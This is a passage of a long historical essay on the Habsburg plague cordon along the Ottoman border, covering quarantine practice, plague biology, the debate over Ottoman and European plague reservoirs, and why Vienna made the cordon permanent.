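# The Habsburg plague cordon on the Ottoman frontier and what it shows about permanent containment

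## What was the cordon, and what was it built to stop?

The Habsburg plague cordon (German *Pestkordon*) was a permanent line of quarantine stations and armed guards, about 1,800 km long, on the land border between the Habsburg Monarchy and the Ottoman Empire. The Habsburg Monarchy was the group of central European lands that one dynasty ruled from Vienna, and the Ottoman Empire held most of the Balkans. From the 1720s until the 1850s, everyone who entered from the Ottoman side had to spend some weeks in isolation at a station before going on, even when there was no plague. The Habsburg government wanted the cordon to keep the disease out and to keep the border open for trade, but these aims conflicted.

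One of the people who stopped there was Ruscha, a young Serbian Christian from Grocka, a small Ottoman town on the south bank of the Danube. Johann Paitsch, who directed the quarantine station in the Habsburg border town of Pančevo, recorded in his monthly table that she entered on 15 September 1753 and left on 12 October. That is nearly all anyone knows about her. In *Monitoring migrations*, the historian Jovan Pešalj (2019) filled in the rest from the usual procedure for travellers at Pančevo. Her passage was probably ordinary, because officials noted anything odd in the station's diary and it doesn't mention her.

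In his reconstruction, quarantine extended her trip from several hours to a month. She travelled some thirty kilometres upstream by boat. Border guards met her on the Habsburg bank and walked her through several kilometres of swamp to the town, keeping their distance and saying nothing. At the station, behind a palisade, the surgeon Johann Adam Richter asked who she was and looked her over from afar. He found no sign of disease but still sent her to a room for four weeks, and she had to pay for her own food and firewood. Then she got a certificate of good health and a passport from the town commander, and could go where she liked.

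Ruscha's stay lasted twenty-eight days, counting the first and last days. The health authorities had three alert levels. The normal term was twenty-one days under the healthy regime, twenty-eight under the suspicious regime, and forty-two under the pestilent regime, when the authorities sometimes closed the crossing altogether instead. Ruscha therefore served the suspicious term, even though Pešalj says officials knew her home district to be free of epidemics. Presumably they had received reports of disease in a more distant Ottoman province.

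She was an unusual traveller in some respects. Forty-three of Paitsch's monthly tables survive from between 1752 and 1756. They record 1,127 passages, but Pešalj found only thirty-three women named in them. Most travellers were merchants with their servants, or families coming to settle. The same rule applied to them all, and evading it was a crime. In May 1773 Jovan Radojevics, a sailor from the Habsburg town of Zemun whose ship lay idle on the Danube, slipped over to an Ottoman river island to see a brother he had not met for fourteen years. He stayed three days, and guards arrested him on the way back. He lost four and a half months to the visit, quarantine, a trial and a month of forced labour in irons.

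### The disease

Plague is an infection with the bacterium *Yersinia pestis*, which nobody identified until 1894. It is mainly a disease of rodents. Fleas take in the bacteria when they feed on a sick rat, and when the rat dies they move to another host, which may be a person. In the usual form, bubonic plague, the bacteria multiply in the lymph nodes, which swell into painful lumps called buboes. About half of untreated patients died, according to Pešalj, though the rate varied a lot. Pneumonic plague, a rarer form, infects the lungs and spreads directly from person to person through coughing. Without treatment, it kills almost everyone who catches it.

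Plague symptoms normally appear within about a week of infection, and in pneumonic plague often within a day or two. This matters a great deal for quarantine, because a person with plague cannot carry it for months while seeming well.

### What people thought they were stopping

Nobody in 1753 knew any of this. Many people believed plague was a punishment from God, and governments acted on that belief alongside their medical measures. When plague raged in Ottoman Bosnia in 1764 but did not cross the border, Empress Maria Theresa ordered public prayers of thanks in Hungary and along the frontier.

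Most physicians blamed plague on *miasma*, a poisonous vapour that upset the balance of fluids in a healthy body. Some thought it arose from rotting animals and plants in places like Egypt. A Habsburg decree of 1712 attributed the plague then in Hungary to vapours from the earth. The rival theory was *contagion* by living or at least particulate matter. The Italian physician Girolamo Fracastoro had proposed in 1546 that tiny bodies passed between people by touch, through objects or through the air. He was much closer to the truth, but mainstream physicians did not accept his view until the end of the nineteenth century.

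The quarrel between believers in miasma and believers in contagion mattered less in practice, because the two theories overlapped. Physicians believed miasma could cling to people, animals and goods, and travel with them. Friedrich Wilhelm von Taube, a Habsburg official in Slavonia, claimed in 1777 that a tassel on an officer's sabre had brought plague back from Ottoman territory and sickened everyone who touched it. Someone who held either theory could have told that story and would have wanted the tassel washed.

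They disagreed about whether waiting was necessary. A 1739 Habsburg instruction for staff in plague-stricken Belgrade said that thorough cleaning with boiling vinegar, lye or sulphur smoke destroyed the poison completely. According to the instruction, the quarantine that followed served no medical purpose, and the authorities kept it up only because ordinary people were afraid of anyone who had not been through it. The public was closer to the truth. Sulphur smoke may well have killed fleas, but cleaning could not help someone who was already infected and did not yet feel ill, and only waiting would reveal the infection.

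### Why it could work anyway

A traveller bitten by an infected flea the night before he reached the border would normally be ill by about the eighth day. Even the shortest of the three terms, twenty-one days, left nearly two weeks to spare, and he spent it in a closed room where a surgeon checked on him. Infected fleas in his baggage, however, can survive for weeks in cloth or fur. The historian Eugenia Tognotti argues in *Lessons from the History of Quarantine, from Plague to Influenza A* (2013) that the traditional forty days exceeded the incubation period and also gave the infected fleas and the bacterium itself time to die. Her argument is about forty days, though. Twenty-one days left a generous margin for people but a much thinner one for fleas, so the separate treatment of goods mattered.

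The miasma theory was about half right about which goods were dangerous. Physicians held that the vapour clung to soft and hairy things, so wool, furs and leather, which are good hiding places for fleas, had to be cleaned and often stayed at the station longer than their owners. Grain passed at Pančevo without cleaning, along with metal and wood, because it did not seem like something miasma would stick to. But rats eat grain, and a sack or barge of it is a likely place to find them.

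The rules came more from experience than from theory. Port officials had seen over generations that epidemics slowed when they isolated newcomers, so they kept doing it. The reason for choosing forty days is uncertain; Tognotti mentions Hippocrates on acute illness, Pythagorean number lore and Jesus's forty days in the desert as possible sources. The number suited plague by luck, in the sense that the same procedure did very little against cholera or yellow fever when nineteenth-century governments tried it.

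### Three old Mediterranean tools

*Quarantine* means keeping people, animals or goods that may carry an infection apart from everyone else until enough time has passed to show they are safe. The Adriatic city of Dubrovnik introduced it in 1377, requiring thirty days of isolation for ships from places with plague. The period later rose to forty days, *quarantina* in Italian, which gave the practice its name. In 1423 Venice opened the first permanent quarantine institution, on an island, and in 1471 it made quarantine compulsory for foreign merchants and returning Venetian traders.

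A *cordon* is a line of guards that either stops traffic or forces it through a few points where officials can inspect it. On land, cordons and quarantine stations have to be used together. A ship must come into harbour eventually, but a person on foot can walk around a quarantine station unless someone is watching the fields on either side.

A *health certificate* is a paper in which the authorities at a traveller's last stop vouch that he was healthy when he left. Italian cities began to demand these papers at their gates in the second half of the fifteenth century. By the eighteenth century, travellers from the Ottoman Empire needed one, and the health boards of different states accepted each other's certificates. For example, Emir Ismael, an Ottoman merchant living in Vienna in the 1760s, had entered the Habsburg Monarchy through Venice and did not have to serve a second quarantine.

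The Habsburg cordon used existing methods, but it was new in being permanent. Other states set up land cordons only when an epidemic approached and took them down when it had passed. The Habsburg government had trade privileges in the Ottoman Empire from 1718 and did not want to lose the traffic each time plague came near.

### Where the frontier ran

Nobody can check every person who crosses a border until both sides agree where it is, and such agreement was unusual around 1700. In most of Europe a frontier was in effect a list of villages and of who could tax them. The Habsburg–Ottoman boundary became a line on the ground with the Treaty of Carlowitz in 1699. According to Pešalj, the Habsburg envoys first proposed a demilitarised buffer zone, but the Ottoman envoys refused and asked for a marked boundary like the ones their government already had with Venice and Poland. The first survey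 was rough in places. In the hills between Croatia and Bosnia, the commissioners used single oaks and poplars as reference points.

In 1699 the Habsburgs gained most of Hungary, together with Transylvania and Slavonia, while the Ottomans kept the Banat, a flat province north of the Danube. Two wars then moved the line. The first ended in 1718 with the Treaty of Passarowitz, which pushed the border well south by giving the Habsburgs the Banat, northern Serbia with Belgrade, a strip of Bosnia along the river Sava, and Lesser Wallachia, in what is now southern Romania. The second went badly for the Habsburgs, and in 1739 they gave back all of this except the Banat. Later changes were smaller. In 1775 the Ottomans ceded Bukovina, the north-western corner of Moldavia, which extended the northern end of the line beyond the Carpathians, and in 1791 they gave up two small pieces of territory further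 west. If Ruscha had made her journey in 1735, she would have crossed no border, because Grocka and Pančevo were both Habsburg towns then.

To picture the line as it ran in Ruscha's time, think of a capital J with a very long tail. The tail starts near the Adriatic and runs east, first over dry hills and then along rivers, past Belgrade. At the eastern end the line leaves the Danube and climbs into the Carpathian mountains, which bend round to the north and form the stem of the letter. Hungary lies inside the J, to the north-west, with Vienna beyond it. The Ottoman provinces lie outside, to the south and east. On a modern map the tail begins as the border between Croatia and Bosnia and goes on through northern Serbia; the stem is entirely inside Romania. By 1753 there were eighteen stations on it, and they fell into four stretches, from west to east:

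| What the line followed | Habsburg side | Ottoman side | Quarantine stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hills, then the river Una | Croatia | Bosnia | Rudanovac, Slunj, Kostajnica |
| River Sava, as far as Belgrade | Slavonia and Srem | Bosnia, then Serbia | Gradiška, Brod, Mitrovica, Zemun |
| River Danube, from Belgrade to Orșova | Banat | Serbia | Pančevo, Mehadia |
| Carpathian mountains | Transylvania | Wallachia and Moldavia | Nine, at mountain passes |

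Wallachia and Moldavia were Christian principalities under Ottoman overlordship, so Habsburg officials on the last stretch of the border did not face Ottoman governors directly. Pešalj has mapped the border between 1699 and 1791 and the station networks before and after the war of 1737–39.

### The Military Border

The Military Border, a belt of frontier districts under army rule, lay behind much of this line. The Habsburgs had organised its first districts in the sixteenth century, before the cordon existed, to fight off Ottoman armies and raiders. Families there held land in return for their men's service as border soldiers (*Grenzer*), who were unpaid while they served at home. The families also paid taxes and owed labour on roads and watch houses. In the Slavonian districts, the commanding general also headed the civil administration and the courts, and there were no noble estates or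 free towns to limit his power.

Popescu (2023), in *The Habsburg Military Frontier*, treats the arrangement as a form of military colonialism that was cost-effective for the state. Pešalj thinks calling the border soldiers state serfs would be an exaggeration, but finds them very far from free peasant soldiers. They numbered 65,000 to 70,000 in the late 1760s and the 1770s. Because the Ottomans were mostly at peace, guarding the cordon became the soldiers' main peacetime duty.

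The Military Border reached Transylvania and the Banat only in the 1760s. Before that, other guards watched the frontier there. The men who walked Ruscha through the swamp in 1753 probably belonged to the Banat's provincial militia.

### The main dates

- **1710:** The Habsburg government issued a "plague patent", which Bronza (2019) counts as its first official rules for conduct at the border during epidemics.
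- **1726–1728:** Provisional quarantines on the Ottoman land border turned into permanent ones.
- **1737–1739:** War broke up the first cordon. Plague got as far as Buda, the Hungarian capital, and to the edge of Lower Austria, the province around Vienna.
- **1740–1753:** The Sanitary Court Commission, the health authority in Vienna, built a second cordon along the new boundary, with twelve stations at first and eighteen by the end. In 1753 Maria Theresa made the commission an independent central body, the Sanitary Court Deputation.
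- **1762–1766:** The army extended the Military Border to Transylvania and the Banat.
- **1770:** A general sanitary law put the rules of the cordon into one code. Some historians date the cordon itself from this law, which Pešalj rejects as decades too late.
- **1776:** Maria Theresa abolished the Deputation, and the War Council took over the stations.
- **1780s:** The government shortened the quarantine for travellers.
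- **1850s:** The border checks came to an end. The peace treaty of 1856 after the Crimean War freed the Danube from permanent quarantines, and according to the University of Graz's *From the Plague Front to Sanitary Buffer States*, the permanent cordon no longer existed when the Treaty of Berlin took effect in 1878.
- **1881:** The government dissolved the last of the Military Border.

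## Was the Ottoman Empire a lasting source of plague?

Travellers at Pančevo spent three weeks in isolation even in a healthy year, because the authorities in Vienna assumed that there was always plague somewhere on the Ottoman side. An order to the Banat's provincial administration, dated 27 March 1761, mentioned in passing, as common knowledge, that plague was "almost always present" in Turkey. Pešalj treats the phrase as routine official language.

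The claim that the Ottoman Empire was a lasting source of plague was roughly right for the empire as a whole in 1761, but it would have been wrong in 1500, when plague usually reached Ottoman lands from the Christian west. The claim also doesn't explain what kept the disease going, and the usefulness of a guarded border depends on that.

### How often plague came

Daniel Panzac, a French historian of Ottoman epidemics, counted the years with plague. According to the figures Pešalj takes from his work, Ottoman Europe had epidemics in 41 to 64 years of the eighteenth century, a range that presumably reflects differences between regions. Panzac's figure for western and eastern Europe between 1347 and 1650 is 29 to 61 years per century. So Ottoman Europe in the eighteenth century had plague about as often as the rest of the continent did in the three centuries before 1650.

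Counts for smaller areas vary a good deal. *Venetian Rule and Control of Plague Epidemics on the Ionian Islands* (Konstantinidou, Mantadakis and colleagues, 2009) lists seven waves of plague in the southern Balkans. Three came between 1718 and 1740, the fourth and longest lasted from 1756 to 1765, and three more came between 1782 and 1793. Together they lasted thirty-five years. The paper also cites an older count of only fourteen plague-free years on the Greek peninsula in the whole century. Both can be true if a wave means an epidemic moving across the region, while the older count includes any year in which some town or village had cases.

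There were two long lulls between the waves, from 1741 to 1755 and from 1766 to 1781. During the second, plague still reached Venetian Dalmatia, which bordered Ottoman Bosnia, in 1766 and 1771, and Istanbul had a severe epidemic in 1778. Someone in Vienna reading the news from every Ottoman province would have found plague in most years, even if a single Balkan town might go fifteen years without it.

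All of these numbers are uncertain. Ottoman writers generally used *taun* for bubonic plague and *veba* more loosely for epidemic disease, a distinction that European observers could easily miss. *Beyond the "Fatalistic Turk"* (2026), on the history website Memorients, gives the example of the Istanbul epidemic of 1778, which supposedly killed a third of the city's 600,000 people. Scholars now doubt that plague caused all those deaths. In *Rethinking Disease in Ottoman History*, White (2010) pointed out that ideas about disease in the empire still came mostly from a handful of studies from the late 1970s and early 1980s. Historians of that generation often had no access to Ottoman documents and relied on European travellers. Other fevers that travellers mistook for plague would make the totals too high, and outbreaks in villages that no traveller visited would make them too low. The broad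 picture is probably right despite both kinds of error, but the difference between 41 years and 64 is too uncertain to support firm conclusions.

The near-constant presence of plague was also a fairly late development. Pešalj summarises a chronology by Nükhet Varlık, a historian of Ottoman plague. Before 1517, epidemics came about once every ten years, usually from the Christian states of the Mediterranean. In 1517 the Ottomans conquered Syria and Egypt, gaining major pilgrimage sites, trading centres and caravan routes. From then until 1570, epidemics came about every three years. The conquests of Rhodes in 1522 and Cyprus in 1571 put the eastern Mediterranean under Ottoman control, and ships carried plague faster and further than caravans could. After 1570 plague was present virtually all the time, and Istanbul had become, in Varlık's words, a "self-sustaining plague-producing engine".

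On this account, the Ottoman Empire became a lasting source of plague because it expanded. It connected places that had each had occasional outbreaks, and people moved freely between them without quarantine.

### What kept it going

A *reservoir* is an animal or human population in which an infection persists and from which it can spread again. Writers on plague use this word, or similar ones, for different situations. Plague can persist in wild rodents, whether or not people live nearby. It can persist in a large city, passing between rats, fleas and people as long as births and newcomers supply new victims. Or it can die out in each town and return by ship or caravan, so a region may have plague every few years without containing a reservoir.

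Soldiers on the river Sava could stop a merchant and make him wait, but they could do nothing about infected rodents in the Carpathians.

*No evidence for persistent natural plague reservoirs in historical and modern Europe* (Stenseth, Tao and colleagues, 2022) defines a natural plague reservoir as a place where suitable rodents, their fleas and the bacterium can exist indefinitely. The eastern fringe of the Ottoman world very likely had some. *The surveillance of plague among rodents and dogs in Western Iran* reports blood tests on rodents from old plague districts, which indicate that the bacterium still circulates there. Such places can go ten years or longer without a human case before people fall ill again.

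The way plague ended in the empire supports the same conclusion. After the Ottoman government introduced quarantine in 1838, plague disappeared from the Balkans, Syria, Anatolia and Egypt by 1844, but pockets survived until the 1890s in Kurdistan, south-western Arabia and Cyrenaica (now eastern Libya). Wild rodents are the most likely reason it lasted in these outlying districts for half a century after it had disappeared from the great ports.

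Nobody has shown that the Balkans, the region that mattered most to the cordon, had a lasting reservoir of plague in wild rodents. One proposal puts a reservoir there from the sixteenth century to the early nineteenth, but Stenseth and colleagues could not test it properly because they had no data for most of the peninsula. The quick end of Balkan plague around 1840 counts against a wild reservoir, since quarantine doesn't affect wild rodents. This evidence isn't conclusive, because such reservoirs can go a long time without any sign of plague.

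**Rats and people in cities.** The case that Istanbul was a lasting source of plague rests mainly on how often the city had it. People may have mattered more than rats in sustaining epidemics. *A step forward toward solving the main mysteries* (Alfani 2023) cites a tentative estimate that about three-quarters of infections passed from person to person, including through human fleas or lice. The estimate comes from a study of the 1665–1666 plague in Eyam, an English village, so it may not hold for a Mediterranean capital. If it does, a crowded city could have sustained plague with less transmission from rats than the textbook account requires.

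Frequent outbreaks alone cannot prove that plague persisted in Istanbul. Ships and caravans from all over the empire met there and could have brought plague back nearly every year. To tell whether it persisted or was reintroduced, researchers would need bacterial DNA from a series of dated Istanbul burials.

Reimportation through trade has the best direct evidence, and much of it comes from the Ionian Islands, off the west coast of Greece, which belonged to Venice until 1797. Konstantinidou and colleagues searched the Venetian archives and found eleven epidemics on the four main islands in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Most came from the Ottoman mainland opposite or from ports in the south-west of the empire, and only two came along the long-distance Mediterranean shipping routes. Corfu had no plague between 1673 and the early nineteenth century, so the island was not a reservoir,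 even if its neighbours could reinfect it.

The Ottoman Empire probably had plague-carrying wild rodents in its remoter provinces, at least one city where plague seldom died out, and a great deal of traffic in between. The right defence for the Habsburg border depended on how plague crossed Bosnia, Serbia or Wallachia on the last leg of its journey. If it travelled with people and their baggage, as it did on the way to Corfu, guards and quarantine stations were sensible. A reservoir of plague in Balkan rodents would have been much harder to deal with, but there is little evidence for one.

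### Did Europe have reservoirs of its own?

If plague had also persisted permanently in Hungary or the Alps, the cordon could not have kept the Habsburg lands free of it. Outbreaks could have started inside the border even if Vienna had isolated every merchant from Belgrade. Plague's later disappearance from central Europe would also need a different explanation, because the local reservoir would have had to die out for reasons unconnected with the frontier.

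The idea is not far-fetched. Varlık (2017), in *Beyond Eurocentric Histories of Plague*, notes that when Venetian officials investigated the city's outbreaks, they often traced them to its own mainland and not to the sea. The historian Ann Carmichael proposed in 2014 that plague persisted in western Europe, and stressed the links between port cities and the uplands behind them. The Alps are the usual candidate. Stenseth and colleagues collected the main proposals for the centuries after the Black Death, the pandemic that reached Europe in the late 1340s:

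| Proposed reservoir | Proposed period |
|---|---|
| South-central Germany | About 1349 to 1400 |
| Temperate Europe, including East Anglia | About 1348 to 1500 |
| Southern Alps and Pyrenees | About 1348 to 1640 |
| Central Europe | About 1460 to 1640 |
| The Balkans | Sixteenth to early nineteenth century |

Every reservoir in the table except the Balkan one had disappeared by about 1640, some eighty years before the cordon existed. A historian can therefore believe in the Alpine reservoir and still think that by the 1720s plague had to come from outside.

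#### The evidence from old teeth

Plague bacteria in a victim's blood can leave DNA in the pulp of the teeth, where it sometimes survives for centuries. In *Eighteenth century Yersinia pestis genomes reveal the long-term persistence*, Bos, Herbig and colleagues (2016) examined twenty teeth from a mass grave in Marseille for victims of the epidemic's relapse in 1722. They recovered plague genomes from five teeth and compared them with 133 published genomes at 3,109 positions where the DNA varied. When the bacterium reproduces, it passes on small copying errors, so strains that share an error usually share an ancestor. Researchers can therefore use the pattern of errors to build a family tree.

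The Marseille strains form a separate branch that nobody has found in any living plague population. The branch descends from the strains of the Black Death, some 350 years earlier, and many genetic changes had built up along it. Descendants of those strains had therefore been living somewhere for at least three centuries.

Bos and colleagues thought the plague had most plausibly persisted in a host population in Europe or western Asia, but they could not locate it because Marseille was a busy port with connections all over the Mediterranean. Much of western Asia was Ottoman, so the Marseille genomes fit an Ottoman source at least as well as an Alpine one. Alfani counts the Marseille epidemic as a reinfection by sea, like a later one in Mallorca in 1820.

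The other genetic studies have much the same difficulty. *Genotyping Yersinia pestis in Historical Plague* (Seifert, Wiechmann and colleagues, 2016) tested thirty skeletons from two German burial sites that spanned more than 300 years. Eight contained plague DNA, which was identical in all of them at the sixteen positions tested. The team argued from this that plague had persisted in Europe. But sixteen positions are very few, and repeated imports from a single foreign source might also match at all of them.

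*Phylogeography of the second plague pandemic* uses 34 plague genomes from ten European sites. It reports no genetic diversity during the Black Death, followed by a split into several distinct groups, which may have given rise to more than one reservoir "in, or close to, Europe". The words "or close to" matter for the cordon because a reservoir close to Europe could have been in Ottoman territory. *New ancient Eastern European Yersinia pestis genomes illuminate the dispersal of plague* adds four genomes from Poland and southern Russia and allows for either several separate introductions or several reservoirs. It also describes part of a plague genome from the bones of a rat in a Polish ossuary, which is good evidence that Polish rats caught plague but not that they sustained it for generations.

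#### The evidence from soil and rodents

Stenseth and colleagues instead looked for places where plague could live. They divided China, the United States and Europe into squares about ten kilometres across and gathered 44 environmental measurements, including soil chemistry, climate, altitude and the number of species that can host plague. They fitted a statistical model to China, where the reservoirs are well mapped, checked it on the United States, and then applied it to Europe. The model classed only 0.6 per cent of Europe as suitable, in parts of Spain, Portugal, southern France, Italy and eastern Greece. The share was even lower when they used reconstructions of the climate over the past 2,000 years. Europe also has fewer host species, with an average of twelve in an area, compared with fifteen in China and twenty in the United States.

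In the American check, the model classified 77.5 per cent of the United States correctly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 75.9 per cent of the country has no plague reservoir, so a model that predicted "no reservoir" everywhere would have scored almost as well. The model missed nearly half of the real American reservoir area, but it marked about 24 per cent of the country as suitable, which is close to the true total and some forty times the share it marked in Europe. Even if it also missed half of the suitable land in Europe, Europe would still have very little.

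A more serious limit is that the model covers only permanent reservoirs in wild rodents. Stenseth and colleagues accept that shorter-lived ones, lasting decades or even centuries, may have existed in central Europe, the Mediterranean countries and the Balkans. The model also does not test for plague in town rats. *Molecular phylogenies of the plague microbe Yersinia pestis* places Europe's vanished reservoirs in these domestic rats, where the disease lived after people had brought it from Asia. According to the paper, no European landscape since the Ice Age has had the dense colonies of flea-ridden burrowing rodents that wild plague needs.

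Repeated arrivals of plague can easily be mistaken for a lasting local source. *The Third Plague Pandemic in Europe* (Bramanti, Dean and colleagues, 2019) collects 1,692 reported cases from 1899 to 1947, mostly in ports. In East Suffolk, on the English coast, cases appeared repeatedly between 1906 and 1918, and two researchers assumed that plague had become endemic there. A three-year survey caught more than 266,000 rats and found sixty with plague. The local authorities concluded that the infected rats had probably come ashore from grain ships unloading part of their cargo. Plague entered Europe repeatedly in these decades without establishing a lasting reservoir in rodents. But towns were cleaner by then and had different rats, so the same may not have been true in 1600.

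The question remains open in the newest research. *Ancient Origins and Global Diversity of Plague*, from 2025, still lists the ecology of reservoirs among the major unknowns. In 2026, *Lethal plague outbreaks in Lake Baikal hunter-gatherers 5,500 years ago* argued that repeated prehistoric outbreaks in Siberia came from wild rodents. The next closest strains come from northern Europe, about 5,000 km to the west, which supports the idea of a rodent reservoir spanning the continent. That makes wild plague in prehistoric Europe more plausible, but we can infer little from it about Hungary in the 1720s.

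A permanent plague reservoir in wild animals seems unlikely in western or central Europe. A temporary one before 1640 is quite possible, and would help explain why plague came back so often. By the time the Habsburgs built the cordon, there was probably no reservoir left on their side of it from which plague could return. Alfani adds that poor conditions for reservoirs may have made it relatively easy for Europe to get rid of plague.

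### The objection to "Oriental plague"

In the 1830s the English traveller Alexander William Kinglake reached the frontier and looked up at the Ottoman fortress of Belgrade. He felt he had come to the end of "this wheel-going Europe" and would now see "the Splendour and Havoc of The East". *"Oriental Plague" or Epidemiological Orientalism?* (2021) opens with this passage. Such travellers expected plague to be a large part of the havoc.

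Varlık has argued for years that this picture distorted the history of the disease. In her 2017 essay, she writes that the notion of plague "always arriving" from the eastern Mediterranean came from early modern European writing, and that Europeans later used it to justify imposing sanitary control on other nations. In *New Science and Old Sources* (2014), she argues that scholars treated the Ottoman experience as the opposite of Europe's, when both belonged to a single disease zone spanning Europe, Asia and Africa.

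Good evidence supports her view. Before 1517 plague mostly moved from the Christian Mediterranean into Ottoman lands. In 1712 it was in Vienna itself, and an Ottoman governor in Belgrade would have had good reason to quarantine travellers from the north. The Habsburg records are also one-sided, because the stations were set up to examine people coming in. They contain many reports of plague approaching from the south but would rarely show an infection that a Habsburg subject carried the other way.

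People in the Ottoman Empire did try to escape plague, although European writers also blamed the disease there on Muslim fatalism, the supposed belief that nobody should try to escape a fate sent by God. Memorients cites a Venetian envoy who reported from Istanbul in 1592 that the belief against fleeing was in decline, and that he had seen the mufti, the city's chief religious authority, leave for his garden to avoid the plague. In 1792 villagers in Ottoman Serbia took their cattle deep into the forest and lived in straw huts until an epidemic had passed, while the garrison of Smederevo shut itself in its fortress. Pešalj doubts that religion or medicine had much to do with why the Ottomans introduced quarantine late, and cites the historian Birsen Bulmuş for a commercial explanation, that the government had less to gain from protecting the empire's sea trade because foreigners controlled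 it.

Still, the evidence supports the 1761 remark, and some of the best comes from Varlık's own research. *The plague that never left* (Varlık, 2020) describes a disease that returned every decade or so after the Black Death, and sometimes more often. Varlık criticizes historians for neglecting this long Ottoman record, but she does not deny that plague was there. On the other side of the border, plague had been retreating from Italy, Spain and Portugal since the 1670s and from Scandinavia and the Baltic since 1715. A health official in Vienna in 1761 had to act on where plague was that year, and it was mostly to the south and east.

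Some European writers mistook a difference that had lasted a few generations for a permanent feature of the East. They often counted Russia as part of the East too, which helped them fit the epidemic that killed about 50,000 people in Moscow in 1771 into their view.

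## Why did Vienna make a temporary measure permanent?

For a long time, the belief that there was always plague somewhere on the Ottoman side did not persuade Vienna to set up a permanent cordon. Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, the Habsburg commissioner for the new border of 1699, proposed one soon after the peace, but according to Pešalj, the government did not accept the idea. Until the late 1720s, like other states, it set up temporary cordons and removed them after each epidemic. By then, one of these had failed badly and another had partly succeeded, and the Habsburgs had gained a trade that they did not want to keep interrupting.

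### The provisional cordons

Plague entered Hungary in 1709, towards the end of a long rebellion against Habsburg rule. In October 1710 Emperor Joseph I ordered a cordon between Hungary and Inner Austria, the group of provinces south of Vienna. Cavalry patrolled the edges of the infected districts, and travellers had to pass through guarded quarantine stations. This line ran well inside the monarchy and was meant to protect Austria from plague in Hungary, so it did nothing to stop plague entering Hungary from the Ottoman provinces.

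In *The Transitional Empire*, Ingrao and Pešalj write that the stations effectively prevented unauthorised contact. Plague still reached Inner Austria, Upper Austria and Bohemia. Pešalj's later account places it in Vienna in 1712, though the city's main epidemic came the following year.

Malis (2024), in *Räumliche Dimension der Seuchenbekämpfung*, used 1,193 letters and reports to reconstruct how Lower Austria tried to keep out the plague. On 25 November 1712 an imperial patent closed the province's border with Hungary except at fifteen crossings, which were open only to people who had served a quarantine on the Hungarian side. At least 149 people, mostly mounted patrols and guards with a handful of medical men, enforced the closure from 53 places near the border. Under the patent, they had to smoke letters from Hungary and draw them through vinegar, and could shoot at anyone who tried to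 force a way through. Officials also put up gallows as a warning, as Scheutz (2020) describes in *Göttlicher Zorn, Pestlazarette und Donauinseln*. They exempted Hungarian oxen because Vienna depended on them for meat, but the drovers had to keep their distance from other people and drive the animals through water several times.

These measures came too late, as Bruck an der Leitha, a town on the Austrian side, had plague before the patent appeared. In February 1713 the authorities dropped the quarantine for travellers from three Hungarian counties, because there seemed to be very little plague left in Hungary. The disease kept spreading within Lower Austria. From August 1713 it ran quarantines to protect its neighbours from its own inhabitants, and by April 1714 officials had listed 118 places in the province as infected.

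Nobody knows how many people died in Vienna, which had about 120,000 inhabitants with its suburbs. A count from the city's death registers gives 2,509, and a chronicle of 1739 gives 8,664. Scheutz thinks the chronicle's figure is clearly too high and the register count too low, because the inspectors missed many of the dead and rarely named plague as the cause. The epidemic was perhaps a third as deadly as that of 1679–80, but it had spread from Transylvania through Hungary to the capital, past every cordon on the way.

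The next attempt, during the plague of 1718–19, went better. The plague was extremely virulent in the Romanian lands, according to Luca's *The Plague of 1718–19 and its Impact on the Foreign Trade*. In 1719 the government closed the Ottoman border and again set up cordons. Vienna and the Austrian and Bohemian provinces escaped, but Hungary and the newly conquered territories of northern Serbia and Lesser Wallachia did not. So provisional cordons could protect the old core of the monarchy if the government was willing to leave the eastern half exposed and stop trade each time.

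### The trade that closures interrupted

Before 1718 the Habsburgs had less trade with the Ottoman Empire to lose. The peace of 1699 had promised Habsburg merchants safety and free trade, but not the terms given to French, English and Dutch merchants, who paid the Ottomans a single customs duty of three per cent and no other taxes. Habsburg envoys tried several times between 1704 and 1714 to get the same terms, and failed.

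A commercial treaty signed at Passarowitz in 1718, separate from the peace treaty, let subjects of each empire visit every market in the other, pay a single three per cent duty and stay outside the jurisdiction of local courts. The main restriction was that Habsburg ships could not enter the Black Sea ports. Officials in Vienna expected to buy raw materials directly from Ottoman producers, sell them finished goods and run a huge surplus. Trade grew throughout the eighteenth century and peaked between 1775 and 1815, but Pešalj says the Habsburgs bought more from the Ottomans than they sold to them for the whole century.

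Temporary cordons suited this plan badly. *Austrian Measures for Prevention and Control of the Plague Epidemic* (Bronza 2019) reports that under Leopold I, who died in 1705, the rule was already to stop all traffic with the Ottoman Empire during a plague epidemic. For the provinces next to the border, it lists 41 plague years in the eighteenth century for Serbia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and 45 for Wallachia and Moldavia. If the government had applied Leopold's rule to these neighbours alone, it would have closed parts of the border in at least two years out of five. This is a crude estimate, because an epidemic might last only a few months or stay in one district. Still, a merchant setting out from Sofia with a load of wool could not have known whether the border would be open when he got there. A permanent quarantine would add several weeks to every trip, but he could plan for the delay.

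Ports had long had permanent quarantines of this kind, and in the 1720s the Habsburgs set them up at their Adriatic ports, Trieste and Rijeka, modelled on Venetian regulations. Balázs and Foley (2010), in *The Austrian success of controlling plague in the 18th century*, describe the land cordon as an adaptation of the same method, with seaport-type stations on the main trade routes and a traditional line of guards between them. Venice managed its own land border in Dalmatia more cheaply, with escorted caravans and provisional cordons, but it had the Adriatic between Dalmatia and the capital, while Vienna had no such barrier between itself and Transylvania.

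Historians disagree somewhat about the order of causes. Pešalj puts commerce first and argues that the cordon's official purpose was to protect free travel from epidemics. Jesner (2022) writes in *Cordon Militaire* that increased trade brought the threat of plague, which turned a military cordon into a sanitary one. These accounts are compatible. If the government had cared only about plague, it would have been simpler to close the border and keep it closed than to build stations.

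Commerce explains why the border was normally open, but health came first when plague was close. In the summer of 1763, with an epidemic in Bosnia, the Sanitary Court Deputation stopped all traffic across that part of the border. This cut off grain to Lika, a poor district at the western end of the line. The Deputation told the War Council that it preferred food shortages, which the treasury would make up for, to letting the infection in. In December plague broke out in Venetian Dalmatia, and local commanders closed that border too. Severe hunger had already spread through several districts, and the commanding general feared that the whole population might leave for Bosnia or Dalmatia.

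### From emergency to routine, 1723–1731

The change came in small steps, and it isn't clear that anyone planned it from the start. In July 1723 the Sanitary Court Commission in Vienna ended the quarantine for people entering Habsburg Serbia but kept it for some goods. In September 1726, after news of plague in Istanbul and the Peloponnese, the commission told the army to impose a twenty-one-day quarantine on everyone crossing the land border. Some crossings already had permanent buildings. In October the commission appointed physicians to the two main stations.

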